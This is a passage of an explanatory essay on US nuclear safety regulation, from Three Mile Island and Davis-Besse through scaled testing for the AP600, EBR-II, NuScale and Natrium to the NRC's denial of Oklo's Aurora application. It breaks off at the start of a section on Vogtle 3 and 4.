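Rules are still necessary. An inspector can check whether a valve is open, but cannot measure the "absorbing concern with safety" that the commission wanted, or fine a company for lacking it. Outsiders can check the valve too, but they can't test what a company says about its own attitude. Rules also protect the engineer who wants to spend money on safety and has to justify it to a manager.

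The plant at Three Mile Island had broken rules before the accident, which makes it a poor example of compliance without safety. Workers had left two valves closed on the backup feedwater lines, in violation of the plant's technical specifications, and the operators did not notice for eight minutes. The relief valve or one near it had also been leaking for weeks. The plant's procedure required the operators to close the backup valve because of the high temperature in the discharge pipe. They left it open and got used to the high reading, so it did not alarm them when the relief valve was actually open. The commission thought the closed feedwater valves made little difference to the outcome, but following the procedure for the leak would probably have prevented the accident. The NRC fined the owner $155,000.

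### What the reforms changed

Many of the reforms were new requirements. The NRC made plants install instruments that show directly whether the relief valve is open, and others that warn when the cooling water is close to boiling. Companies rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before working out the cause. More operators trained on simulators that copied their own control room. The NRC expanded its resident inspector programme and now has at least two full-time inspectors at each plant.

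The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced people from other plants to evaluate how a plant is run, and it circulates reports of events like the one at Davis-Besse. Its evaluators can criticise poor management or a careless control room without having to show that anyone broke a rule. Company executives take its ratings seriously, partly because the ratings affect insurance costs. But INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so the public cannot judge how demanding they are.

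The NRC also began to judge plants more by results. A rule it issued in 1991 requires companies to set goals for how reliably their important equipment should work and to act if the equipment falls short. Since 2000 the NRC has published performance indicators for each plant and used them to adjust its inspections.

Reactor performance improved after the accident. The typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, fewer than two in 1990 and none in most years by 2000. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. Fewer sudden shutdowns mean fewer chances for an accident to start, as the 1979 accident did after a loss of feedwater. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reforms, because companies were also gaining experience and had strong financial reasons to keep their reactors running.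 High output is only indirect evidence of safety, since a company can raise it by postponing an inspection.

Davis-Besse provided a more direct test on 9 June 1985, when it lost all its feedwater. An operator's error and equipment failures disabled both backup pumps, and the steam generators boiled dry in about 15 minutes. The relief valve opened, as it had in 1977. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), the NRC estimated that the core could have begun to uncover in 37 minutes if the operators had not restored the feedwater. They restored it and kept the core covered, which suggests that operators had become better at handling this kind of accident, although the plant had not become much better at preventing it.

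One reform after 1979 gave each shift a technical adviser, an engineer who could help the crew understand an unfamiliar event. After the 1985 event, the NRC's staff checked whether these advisers were available. According to NRC's *Issue 125*, they were in the control room or immediately available at most plants, and the staff found deficiencies at three. The staff dealt with those three separately and dropped the general issue.

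### The hole in the reactor head

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a cavity beside it. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Water had leaked through the crack for years and evaporated, and the concentrated acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Over an area several inches across, only the lid's stainless steel lining remained, about a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure and had started to bulge.

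If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost water through a hole in its lid. Emergency cooling should be able to handle such a leak, but engineers later found that debris could have clogged the screens and damaged the pumps the plant needed to recirculate the spilled water. The NRC estimated that the plant's condition in the year before the discovery carried a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, 120 reactors running for a year would carry the same risk.

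The reforms had created many chances to notice the corrosion, because resident inspectors worked at the plant and INPO's teams visited it. Rust had been clogging air filters in the containment, and in 2000 workers photographed red-brown deposits running down from the lid. The owner, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly put off cutting larger openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. Meanwhile the plant ran well, and the NRC regarded it as a good performer. The performance indicators had become another set of requirements that a plant could meet while a problem they didn't cover got worse.

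Davis-Besse's licence also allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor vessel, a rule that should have caught the problem. Unlike the Three Mile Island operators, who in 1979 followed a rule that was wrong for their situation, FirstEnergy had the right rule in 2002 but did not look hard enough to find out that it was breaking it. Replacing rules with a general commitment to safety would not have helped, because FirstEnergy's commitment had failed.

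The NRC had nearly found the hole earlier. After another plant discovered dangerous nozzle cracks in 2001, the agency required every similar plant to provide written information and asked the most vulnerable ones to inspect by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant, then settled for a shutdown in mid-February.

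The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision. The inspector general also found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended the staff's technical judgement. The applicant bears the burden of proof for a licence, whereas the staff bore it for an order, but they would have had to show only that the evidence no longer supported reasonable assurance, not that there was a hole in the lid.

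FirstEnergy had also told the NRC that its earlier inspections of the lid were more thorough than they were, so the agency's evidence was weaker than it knew. The company paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine, and in 2006 it agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, admitting that employees had knowingly misled the agency.

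## New designs without operating experience: the AP600

Davis-Besse had been running for about 24 years when workers found the hole in its reactor's lid, and engineers could compare the plant with dozens of similar ones. The developer of a new kind of reactor has no such record, so it has to show why results from calculations and small test rigs should apply to the full-size plant.

### What 10 CFR 50.43(e) requires

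The NRC's rule for designs without operating experience is 10 CFR 50.43(e), in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*. It covers designs that "differ significantly" from the light water reactors licensed before 1997, and any design that uses "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to stay safe. A passive system works by gravity, natural circulation or stored pressure instead of pumps.

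An applicant can meet the rule without building a full plant if it shows that:

- analysis, tests, experience or a combination of them demonstrates how each safety feature performs;
- the effects of the features on one another are acceptable, on the same kinds of evidence;
- enough data exist to check the computer programs over normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents, including with an equilibrium core, the steady mix of fresh and used fuel that a reactor reaches after several refuellings.

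Otherwise the applicant has to test a prototype over the same range of conditions. The eCFR defines a prototype as a plant for testing new safety features, similar to the later plants in its features and size. Accident tests on an unproven reactor could go wrong, so the NRC may restrict the prototype's location and operation, or require extra safety features during the tests. A prototype costs about as much as a power station and earns little during testing, so developers usually prefer smaller test rigs.

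The requirement for data mostly prevents an applicant from demonstrating a feature by calculation alone, which the word "analysis" seems to allow. A calculation is weak evidence until someone has compared the computer program with measurements. The rule applies to design certifications, combined licences and operating licences, but not to construction permits. A company that uses Part 50 can therefore start building before it has all the data, as the owners of Fermi 1 did.

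### Cooling by gravity

Westinghouse applied in June 1992 for certification of the AP600, a 600-megawatt pressurised water reactor, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* (1998). The NRC then kept the same requirements in Part 52 until it moved them to 50.43(e) in 2007.

The AP600's safety systems need no pumps or diesel generators, only natural forces once they have started, as Westinghouse's *AP1000 PIRT and Scaling Assessment* (2001) explains. After a small leak, the plant should cool itself in these steps:

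1. Two tanks of cold water, which sit above the reactor's pipes and share its pressure, drain into the vessel.
2. As their level falls, instruments open valves in four stages to let steam out and lower the pressure.
3. Other tanks, under gas pressure, add water as the reactor's pressure falls.
4. When the reactor is at nearly the same pressure as the containment, a tank of about half a million gallons drains into it by gravity.
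5. Steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment, which air and a film of water cool from outside, and the water runs back towards the reactor.

A column of water ten metres high, roughly what the large tank provides, exerts a pressure of about 14 pounds per square inch. The reactor normally runs at about 2,250 pounds per square inch. Water can therefore flow in by gravity only after the plant has released nearly all its pressure, and an error of a few pounds per square inch can change whether the calculation shows it flowing in. Existing programs had been written for plants with powerful pumps, where that accuracy was unnecessary. The steps also depend on one another, since the level in one set of tanks determines when the valves open, so testing each part alone could not show whether the whole sequence works.

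### The test programme

One of the two kinds of test Westinghouse used, the separate-effects test, examines a single component or process. Engineers in Italy blew steam through a full-size sparger, the perforated pipe that releases it into the large tank. Others poured water over a full-size section of the containment dome to see whether it spread evenly. Early tests, from 1986 to 1989, showed that the unusual features were feasible. Later ones supplied data for the safety analysis and for checking the programs, according to *Requirements for Further Technical Information*, a section of Westinghouse's design document for the larger AP1000.

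Integral tests run the systems together in a model of the whole cooling circuit, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Westinghouse first planned to do this only at low pressure, on a rig called APEX at Oregon State University. NRC staff also wanted tests at full height and pressure, so Westinghouse added a programme at SPES-2 in Italy. The NRC paid for its own tests at APEX and at the ROSA facility in Japan.

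| | APEX | SPES-2 | ROSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height compared with the AP600 | 1/4 | Full | Full |
| Volume compared with the AP600 | 1/192 | 1/395 | About 1/30 |
| Highest pressure (pounds per square inch) | 400 | Full, about 2,250 | Full, about 2,250 |
| Speed of events | Twice as fast | Same as the plant | Same as the plant |
| Main weakness | Cannot reproduce the high-pressure phase | Very narrow pipes, large heat losses | One cold pipe in each loop, where the AP600 has two |

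According to *APEX Test Facility Description*, the APEX team had to meet the nuclear industry's quality assurance rules for calibrating instruments and keeping records because the results would support a licence application. The NRC, Westinghouse and the Energy Department all audited the rig.

### How to shrink a power station

A passive plant stays safe if water reaches the core faster than decay heat boils it away. To be useful, a test rig must have the same ratio between these two rates as the plant, and this requirement largely determines the rig's dimensions.

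Ignoring friction, water falling through a height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In APEX, at a quarter of the height, it moves half as fast. It also has only a quarter as far to go, so events take half as long. APEX holds 1/192 of the plant's water, and its pipes have about 1/48 of the cross-section. The time a tank takes to drain is its volume divided by the flow, so compared with the plant it is

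(1/192) ÷ (1/48 × 1/2) = 1/2

The time needed to boil the water away is proportional to volume divided by heating power. For that to be half as long too, the heaters must supply 1/96 of the plant's power:

(1/192) ÷ (1/96) = 1/2

The AP600's core produces about 1,940 megawatts of heat at full power. Decay heat in the first minutes after shutdown is typically 3 percent of that, or 58 megawatts. The APEX heaters had a capacity of about 600 kilowatts, which is 1/96 of that decay heat.

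SPES-2 has the plant's full height, so speeds and times match, but its volume, cross-section and power are 1/395 of the plant's. By simple scaling, a pipe with 1/395 of the cross-section has about 1/20 of the diameter, so each litre of water touches about 20 times as much metal. Heat escapes through the pipe walls, and in an accident that lasts for hours the loss can be comparable to the decay heat. Operators can turn up the heaters to compensate, but they add heat only in the core, while the circuit loses heat along its whole length.

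Narrow pipes also change how steam and water flow together. In a wide horizontal pipe, water tends to run along the bottom with steam above it. Whether it does so depends on the Froude number, *v*/√(*gD*), where *v* is the speed and *D* the diameter. Compared with the plant, simple scaling gives

SPES-2: 1 ÷ √(1/20) ≈ 4.5  and  APEX: 0.5 ÷ √(1/7) ≈ 1.3

Steam and water should therefore separate in APEX much as they would in the plant, but mix too readily in SPES-2. A designer can correct this by widening the pipe, but a wider pipe holds too much water unless it is also shorter, and a shorter pipe has less friction. No small rig can keep height, volume, pipe shape and heat loss all in proportion.

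APEX, by contrast, is less accurate at the start of an accident, because steam at its pressure of 400 pounds per square inch is only about one-seventh as dense as at the real plant's 2,250. By the time the large tank drains, the real plant would also be close to atmospheric pressure, and this difference disappears. SPES-2 was therefore better suited to the first phase of an accident and APEX to the later ones.

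The designers of APEX compared many more ratios than these. According to *Scaling analysis for the OSU AP600 test facility (APEX)*, they were the first to design an integral rig by hierarchical two-tiered scaling. In this method, analysts write equations for the mass, momentum and energy in the whole system during each phase of an accident, then divide every term by a reference term to get ratios without units. They compare each ratio for the rig with the plant's, then do the same for individual processes, such as steam condensing in a tank. They often accept a ratio within a factor of two of the plant's.

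That tolerance was acceptable because the rigs were there to test the computer programs. It would be far too loose for inferring the plant's behaviour directly from a rig's measurements. A program has to predict what happens both in SPES-2, which has narrow pipes, and in APEX, which runs at low pressure. If it predicts both correctly, it probably models the physics correctly, and engineers have more reason to trust it for a plant that has neither distortion.

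Agreement between rigs helps in the same way. Engineers simulated the same complete loss of power in APEX and ROSA, and *Comparative Study of Station Blackout Counterpart Tests in APEX and ROSA/AP600* found reasonable agreement on when the pressure fell and how fast the tanks drained. The two rigs distort the plant's behavior in different ways, so they are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer by chance. But agreement does not rule out errors from a weakness the rigs share, just as backup pumps do not protect against a fault that disables all of them. All three rigs were far smaller than the plant, and none had a chain reaction.

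### What the tests found

In the accidents that Westinghouse had to analyse, the heated core stayed covered with water. The tests also produced two unexpected effects. In APEX, a drained tank sometimes refilled because the steam inside it condensed and the drop in pressure drew water back up. During long-term cooling, the flow through the core rose and fell in slow cycles. Neither effect uncovered the core, but both were difficult for the computer programs to reproduce.

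The NRC used the data to check its own programs as well as Westinghouse's, so it did not have to take the company's calculations on trust. It had also assessed how reliable each test rig was. *Investigation of the applicability and limitations of the ROSA Large-Scale Test Facility*, written for the agency, concluded that ROSA could reproduce most of what engineers expected of the AP600 but was less reliable for slow accidents and for those in which the two sides of the plant behave differently. The NRC certified the design in December 1999, more than seven years after Westinghouse applied.

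Nobody built an AP600. Westinghouse enlarged the design into the AP1000, whose core produces about three-quarters more heat, and wanted to reuse the AP600 test results. The NRC accepted most of them. The main exception concerned the last stage of pressure-relief valves. Higher power produces more steam, and fast-moving steam can carry water out through the valves before the water reaches the core. The NRC found that Westinghouse had not shown that the AP600 tests covered the conditions needed to check how its computer programs calculated this effect.

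Engineers rebuilt APEX to represent the AP1000 and ran new tests. *AP1000 Design Basis Event Simulation at the APEX-1000 Test Facility* describes these tests. The NRC sponsored eight more tests, all simulating accidents beyond the design basis.

### Switching off the pumps at EBR-II

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho provided evidence that an electrically heated test rig cannot. It was a small sodium-cooled reactor with metal fuel, which Argonne National Laboratory ran for the government. On 3 April 1986, after two years of milder tests, its engineers disabled the automatic shutdown for two experiments at full power, 62.5 megawatts of heat. In the morning they switched off the pumps that sent sodium through the core. In the afternoon they restarted the reactor and cut off the system that removed heat from the sodium. They did not insert the control rods in either test.

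The chain reaction died away both times without damaging the fuel. With the pumps off, the hottest sodium reached roughly 700 °C, well below its boiling point of 883 °C. The heat made the core and its supports expand, so more neutrons escaped without causing fission and the power fell. Metal fuel helped because it conducts heat well and runs relatively cool. Fuel that runs much hotter also cools much more as the power drops, which tends to push the power back up. Natural circulation and a large pool of sodium then dealt with the decay heat.

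The AP600 rigs modelled the flow of water and steam without a nuclear reaction, whereas EBR-II was a complete reactor with real fuel. But the EBR-II result came from one small core. Sodium thins as it heats, which lowers the power in a small core because neutrons escape easily, but can raise it in a larger one. The tests also heated the whole core, whereas a local fault, like the blockage at Fermi 1, may melt fuel before the rest of the core gets hot enough to reduce the power.

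### NuScale and Natrium

NuScale's small light water reactor uses no coolant pumps, even in normal operation. The company grew out of work at Oregon State University, where its co-founder José Reyes had led the scaling analysis for APEX. It tested the design there on another electrically heated rig, one-third the reactor's height. The NRC certified the original 50-megawatt version in 2023 and approved a 77-megawatt version in May 2025. According to Beyond Nuclear (2026), a group that opposes nuclear power, the Energy Department pledged $1.4 billion and a site for the first plant, but the project was cancelled.

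A problem with NuScale's design shows why the NRC asks how safety features affect one another. In some accidents, water boils in the core and leaves behind its boron, which absorbs neutrons, while the steam condenses elsewhere into almost pure water. If that water then surged into the core, the chain reaction could restart. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pressed this point in 2020, near the end of the first review, and NuScale added holes inside the vessel to keep the boron mixed. An electrically heated test rig could not have revealed this danger by itself, because it has no chain reaction.

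TerraPower's Natrium is closer to EBR-II. It also uses liquid sodium and metal fuel, but it produces about 840 megawatts of heat, some 13 times as much. Its developers can draw on EBR-II's fuel records and use the 1986 tests to check the programs that model the larger core. In March 2026 the NRC granted a construction permit for the first Natrium plant, at Kemmerer in Wyoming. TerraPower will have to satisfy 50.43(e) when it seeks the operating licence.

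### Relying on another department's approval

EBR-II never needed an NRC licence, because the Atomic Energy Act exempts the Energy Department and its contractors (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The War Department can also run reactors without a licence if the President directs it to. The NRC's final rule of October 2026 adds a paragraph, 50.43(f), on how a commercial applicant may use such a reactor. That provision matters more now that the Energy Department is authorising private test reactors under a pilot programme.

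The wording changed during the year. The NRC (2026) proposed in April to add earlier authorisation as a third alternative in 50.43(e), joined to the others by "or". Under that wording, an application could have qualified by including "consideration of relevant information" from an authorised design that had "demonstrated the ability to function safely". On a literal reading, the applicant would have needed neither the data nor the prototype.

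In the final version, the NRC moved the option to its own paragraph and required applicants to identify how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations, "including § 50.43(e)". Applicants must also show that the commercial plant meets NRC requirements wherever it differs from the authorised one. The applicant must therefore still demonstrate each safety feature, the effects between features and the adequacy of its data, but it may now cite another department's authorisation as part of that demonstration.

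Supporters have a reasonable case. If the Energy Department has already reviewed a pump's test results, a second team gains little by repeating the review. The NRC expects savings for itself and for applicants, although it could not quantify them. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, described the benefit more modestly. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) quotes him as saying that good applications that show how the earlier results apply to NRC requirements will help the staff work more efficiently. A reactor that has run can also supply data that no electric rig provides.

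Beyond Nuclear and twelve other groups asked the NRC in May to withdraw the proposal. They objected that it did not define "safe" or relate the term to adequate protection. They also argued that the NRC would be accepting the Energy Department's findings without verifying them, even though the department promotes nuclear power and Congress had split up the AEC in 1974 to separate promotion from regulation. They said the 1974 law requires the NRC to license any reactor operated to demonstrate its commercial suitability, so the Energy Department should not authorise such reactors by itself.

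The October wording answers much of the complaint that mere "consideration" would replace proof, but it does less to protect the NRC's independence. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to concentrate on new risks and not revisit risks the other departments have addressed, which makes it awkward for a reviewer to reopen a question that the Energy Department answered badly. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) notes that critics see the President's orders as a threat to the NRC's independence. Beyond Nuclear cites a report that an official from the Department of Government Efficiency told the commissioners to "rubber-stamp" designs that the other departments had approved. Commissioners have said that the NRC will not shirk its responsibilities.

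Much will depend on whether applicants rely on another department's data or on its conclusions. Measurements from a demonstration reactor are useful whoever authorised it, and 50.43(e) already allowed applicants to use tests and experience from anywhere. The department's judgement that the reactor was safe is weaker evidence for a commercial plant, which may be larger, run for decades and stand closer to a town. A few months of smooth operation would also not satisfy most of 50.43(e). The reactor would not have reached an equilibrium core, and its operation would provide little evidence about accidents unless engineers deliberately disturbed it, as was done at EBR-II.

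The NRC's guidance for staff and applicants took effect on 23 November. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026), the guidance is voluntary and maps the agency's requirements only in selected areas, so applicants will have to make the rest of the comparison themselves.

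## An incomplete application: Oklo's Aurora

Westinghouse spent years testing the AP600's safety systems before the NRC certified the design. Oklo, a California start-up, based its application for the much smaller Aurora reactor on the claim that no credible accident could release radioactive material. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 without starting the full technical review. The staff found that Oklo had not shown how it reached this claim, but did not conclude that the claim was wrong.

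### A very small reactor

The Aurora would have produced 4 megawatts of heat and about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, according to the NRC's project page, *Aurora*. Oklo wanted to build it at Idaho National Laboratory, the government site where EBR-II had run. Like EBR-II, it would have used fast neutrons and metal fuel, but heat pipes would have replaced the pumped sodium. A heat pipe is a sealed tube containing a little liquid metal, which evaporates at the hot end, condenses at the cool end and flows back, carrying heat without a pump.

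Oklo's *Final Safety Analysis Report* (2020) gives the decay heat as 153 kilowatts half a minute after shutdown and 21 kilowatts a day later. The one-day figure is about the output of ten household heaters, compared with up to 30 megawatts for a large plant. The core would sit among tens of tons of metal. By a rough calculation, 21 kilowatts would warm 30 tonnes of steel by about 5 °C an hour even if no heat escaped.

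The design also enclosed the fuel in steel cans, inside a sealed capsule and a sealed outer shell, and there was no high pressure to drive material out. Any one of three shutdown rods could stop the chain reaction. All this makes it plausible that the Aurora would have been safe, but Oklo still had to demonstrate it.

### The maximum credible accident

Oklo based its demonstration on the maximum credible accident. US regulators used this term around 1960 for the accident, caused by a single equipment failure or operating error, that would release the most radioactive material. For light water reactors, this was a large pipe break followed by melting of the core.

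Oklo argued that the rules did not require every applicant to assume a meltdown, and that a designer could make a serious release so unlikely that it was no longer credible. The company considered faults inside the plant and 36 external hazards, such as earthquakes, and grouped the faults by their physical effect. It then analysed the two most demanding cases, an unintended rise in power and a loss of the normal means of removing heat. It concluded that no credible accident at the site would lead to a release.

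This argument depends heavily on the word "credible", because the calculation excludes any accident that the applicant judges not credible. As with the Reactor Safety Study's event trees, a reviewer needs to know how the analysts searched for accidents as well as what they calculated for the ones they found.

### Four questions before the review

Oklo applied for a combined licence on 11 March 2020. A combined licence requires a complete design, but the NRC staff found so many gaps in the application that they could not draw up a review schedule. They would normally have listed the gaps and given the company up to six months to fill them before accepting the application. Instead they accepted it on 5 June and created a two-step review, described in the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022). Step 1 would settle four basic questions in about five months,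 and Step 2 would be the full review. The staff hoped to finish both within the usual 36 months.

| Question in Step 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| What is the maximum credible accident? | Still open at the denial |
| Which components are safety-related? | Still open at the denial |
| What does the quality assurance programme cover? | Merged into the question about components in November 2020 |
| Which regulations apply? | Closed in November 2020, although the staff had not yet judged the exemptions Oklo wanted |

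### No safety-related components

Oklo treated a function or feature as safety-related only if the plant needed it to keep radiation doses outside the site below the legal limit. Its analysis predicted that the worst credible accident would release no radioactive material. Oklo therefore concluded that the plant needed no safety-related components to control the chain reaction, remove heat or retain radioactive material.

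Under this conclusion, no component in the Aurora would have had to meet the strictest quality rules. Oklo's requests for exemptions from emergency planning rules also depended on the accident analysis, so a mistake in choosing the accident would have weakened several other protections at once.

The NRC's *Oklo Power LLC Extension of Step 1 Technical Review*, a letter of 17 November 2020, set out what was missing from the application. The staff wanted a systematic search for faults that could start an accident, especially in equipment unique to the Aurora. They asked what criteria Oklo had used to dismiss some failures as "not mechanistically possible". Oklo had also counted an accident as credible only if it began with a single event, and the staff asked why this would cover everything the plant had to withstand.

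Their most concrete objection was to Oklo's assumption that the metal fuel itself would retain all the radioactive fission products. Oklo did not rely on the steel can around the fuel to hold any of them. But published data from EBR-II appeared to show that some of these products escape from metal fuel once about 1 percent of its atoms have split. Elsewhere in its safety report, Oklo had claimed only that "most radionuclides" would stay in the fuel. The can might well have held the rest, but if Oklo had relied on it to demonstrate safety, the can might have counted as safety-related.

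The shutdown rods raised a similar difficulty. The NRC's definition of safety-related equipment includes the equipment a plant needs to shut down safely. Oklo's accident calculations modelled an automatic shutdown in which the rods entered the core. In its October 2020 answers to the staff, Oklo also relied mainly on the simplicity of the automatic shutdown system to justify an exemption from cybersecurity rules. The reactor might have survived without the rods, because its power would tend to fall as it heated up. But Oklo needed to explain why equipment in its analysis did not need the usual assurance that it would work.

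### Concepts and repeatable methods

Oklo responded with two topical reports in July 2021, one on choosing the maximum credible accident and one on classifying components. It wrote them as general methods that other companies could use too. In Reuters Events' *Oklo methodology reports help clear path for licensing a new generation*, co-founder Caroline Cochran gave this as one reason for writing them.

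The staff declined to review either report because each contained "conceptual information, rather than repeatable methodologies". A concept states an aim, such as considering every hazard, while a repeatable method gives instructions detailed enough that two competent teams studying the same reactor should produce much the same list of accidents. In a failure modes and effects analysis, for example, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace what each failure would do to the plant. A reviewer can then look up a heat pipe and see whether the engineers considered a leak.

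Oklo's accident report allowed users to apply all, some or none of the established search methods. When NRC staff rejected the revised version, they wrote in the *Topical Report Completeness Determination* that it did not explain which combinations were acceptable or what users should do instead if they chose none. It also did not specify who should take part in the search or what records to keep. Oklo left that to each company's quality assurance programme, but the staff had never seen a programme that covered it.

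The report on classification had similar gaps. It described the idea of several layers of defence but didn't explain how to check that a design had enough of them. It also relied on "programmatic controls", such as inspections and startup tests, to show that new safety features would work. In another completeness form, the staff objected that such controls can confirm that a company built what it designed, but cannot by themselves show that the design will work, which 10 CFR 50.43(e) requires to be shown before licensing.

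The two sides discussed this at a public meeting (Mazza, 2021, *Summary of September 16, 2021, Meeting*). Oklo offered to add examples of approaches the NRC had accepted before, but the staff wanted specific steps. Oklo said that a general method might not allow them. Instructions that suit every reactor are hard to write, but Oklo had chosen to make the method general. The staff's original questions were about one reactor at one site, and Oklo could have tried to answer them by setting out its own search in full.

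### What the NRC decided

The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022 under 10 CFR 2.108, which allows denial when an applicant fails to respond to a request for information within the time allowed. Oklo had sent answers in October 2020, so the NRC was treating an inadequate answer as a failure to respond. That reading is sensible, since otherwise a company could keep its application pending indefinitely by sending useless replies, but Oklo could have contested it.

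The staff denied the application "without prejudice", which left Oklo free to apply again with the missing information. They made no finding that the Aurora was unsafe. Oklo had not met its burden of producing evidence, so the NRC never had to decide whether the evidence was persuasive. The immediate result was still the same as if Oklo had lost on safety, because it had no licence.

Oklo had until 10 February to demand a hearing, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2022). To do so, it had to identify specific errors in the denial and point to the statements that answered the staff's questions. The NRC's *Combined License Application Documents for Aurora*, an index last updated in September 2022, lists no demand for a hearing.

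### Who caused the delay?

Oklo did not publicly dispute the list of gaps at the time. It told World Nuclear News (*NRC denies Oklo licence application*) that its application was the first the NRC had accepted for an advanced plant, so everyone had new things to learn. Critics of the NRC more directly blamed its process, which they thought was slow, poorly suited to new designs, and too demanding in the analysis it required for such a small reactor.

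The dates in the NRC's letters and index allow a rough test of these accounts:

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March to 5 June 2020 | 86 | The staff checked and accepted the application |
| 5 June to 18 September | 105 | The two sides met, and the staff prepared their first formal questions |
| 18 September to 30 October | 42 | Oklo prepared its answers |
| 30 October to 2 December | 33 | The staff listed what was still missing |
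| 2 December 2020 to 2 July 2021 | 212 | Oklo asked for a pause, then wrote its two reports |
| 2 July to 5 August | 34 | The staff found the reports incomplete |
| 5 August to 19 October | 75 | Oklo met the staff three times and revised the reports |
| 19 October 2021 to 6 January 2022 | 79 | The staff rejected the revisions and denied the application |

It was Oklo's turn to act for 329 of the 666 days, or about half. The longest of these periods began when Oklo asked the NRC staff to pause the review and stop preparing further questions. The staff later wrote that the technical review had been on hold for half of the time since it began, but by these dates the pause took up 212 of the 580 days between acceptance and denial, a little over a third. During the pause, in early 2021, Oklo discussed the next steps with NRC managers.

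The NRC was slow at the start. It sent its first formal questions more than three months after accepting the application, although one month of that delay was because Oklo was not available for meetings until August. But Oklo knew by mid-November 2020 what the staff wanted and still had not supplied it nearly 14 months later, so a faster agency would probably have reached the same impasse sooner.

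The decision to accept the application is easier to criticise, because the staff did not yet have enough information to plan a review. Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, called the acceptance a "great indicator" that the NRC was ready to license such technologies, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC to begin first-of-a-kind licence review*. If the staff had followed their usual practice, Oklo would have faced the same gaps in June 2020 but would have avoided a formal denial.

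Oklo and the NRC also described their early talks differently. In its cover letter, Oklo (2020) said it had discussed the application's layout with NRC staff since early 2018 and had tested it that year. The NRC agreed the talks had covered many subjects, but said Oklo had not acted on the staff's comments and had later changed the design. Oklo had also tried an early version of an industry method for classifying components and choosing which accidents to analyze, but then used its own method. The NRC endorsed the industry method in June 2020, after Oklo had applied but in time to help with the revisions.

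The complaint that the NRC asked too much of a small reactor has some merit. A 4-megawatt core holds roughly 1/750 as much short-lived radioactive material as a 3,000-megawatt one. Oklo could have used this to argue that even a large release would do little harm outside the site. Instead, it claimed there would be no release, which is harder to prove.

### The larger Aurora

Oklo resumed talks with the NRC in September 2022, according to NucNet, and has since redesigned the reactor. The NRC's page *Oklo Aurora Powerhouse*, updated in December 2025, gives a maximum of 75 megawatts of electricity, 50 times the original output. Sodium now cools the core, and a conventional steam turbine replaces the planned carbon dioxide system. *In a First for Advanced Nuclear* (Patel, 2026) reports that the turbine is already in production in Germany.

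The new design resembles EBR-II more closely, so Oklo can make better use of that reactor's records. But much of the old argument based on the reactor's small size no longer applies. If decay heat grows in proportion to output, then one day after shutdown the core will still give off about a megawatt. Oklo says a passive system for cooling the reactor vessel can remove all of it.

Oklo has also changed how it deals with the NRC. World Nuclear News' *Oklo Inc progressing towards licence application* quotes DeWitte as saying after the denial that the company was trying to present its design "in a manner similar to what the NRC is used to". Oklo has since submitted papers to the NRC staff on the two subjects left open in 2022, safety classification and the faults that can start an accident. Its report on the reactor's principal design criteria is based on existing NRC guidance. The staff accepted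 that report for review within three weeks in August 2025 and later approved it. The approval covers only the criteria, because the staff used Oklo's description of the design as background and did not review it technically.

Meanwhile, Oklo is seeking the Energy Department's permission to run the first plant, through the department's pilot programme for new reactors. In June 2026 the department approved the preliminary safety analysis for the Idaho plant, which covers hazards, possible accidents and safety controls. Nuclear News' *Oklo secures DOE PDSA approval* (2026) describes this as the third of four steps. Oklo still needs the department to approve its final safety analysis before it can start the reactor, and as of June it had announced no progress on that.

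Construction has continued. AlphaSense's *Oklo Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's third-quarter results, mentions structural steel and "safety-related rebar", which suggests that Oklo no longer claims that nothing in the plant is safety-related. In November the Energy Department cleared another Oklo reactor, in Texas, for unrestricted operation. Oklo plans to use it for training and for testing equipment such as control rod drives. But it is a water-cooled pool reactor for making isotopes, so it can provide little evidence of how a sodium-cooled Aurora would behave in an accident.

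Oklo will also need an NRC licence for commercial operation. In 2025 NRC staff carried out a readiness assessment of the first part of a new application, which covers the site and the environment, and began looking at material for the next part. Under the October 2026 rule, Oklo may cite the Energy Department's authorisation when it applies, but it must still show the NRC how it searched for possible accidents and which components must work to prevent a radioactive release.

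## The plant as built: Vogtle 3 and 4

Even if Oklo convinces the NRC that its design is safe, the finished plant may not match it. A design review covers only drawings and calculations, so it can't catch a supplier who later ships the wrong part or an electrician who runs two cables too close together. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only US reactors to have operated under a combined licence, so they are the best example of how the NRC looks for such differences. Both are AP1000s, the enlarged version of the AP600.

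The NRC issues a combined licence, which includes permission to operate, before the plant is built. The licence therefore contains a list of checks, the ITAAC, to establish whether the finished plant matches the approved design. In 1992 Congress required the Commission to ensure that the company carries out the inspections, tests and analyses prescribed in the licence, as the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria Closure Verification Process* recounts.

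### From licence to fuel loading

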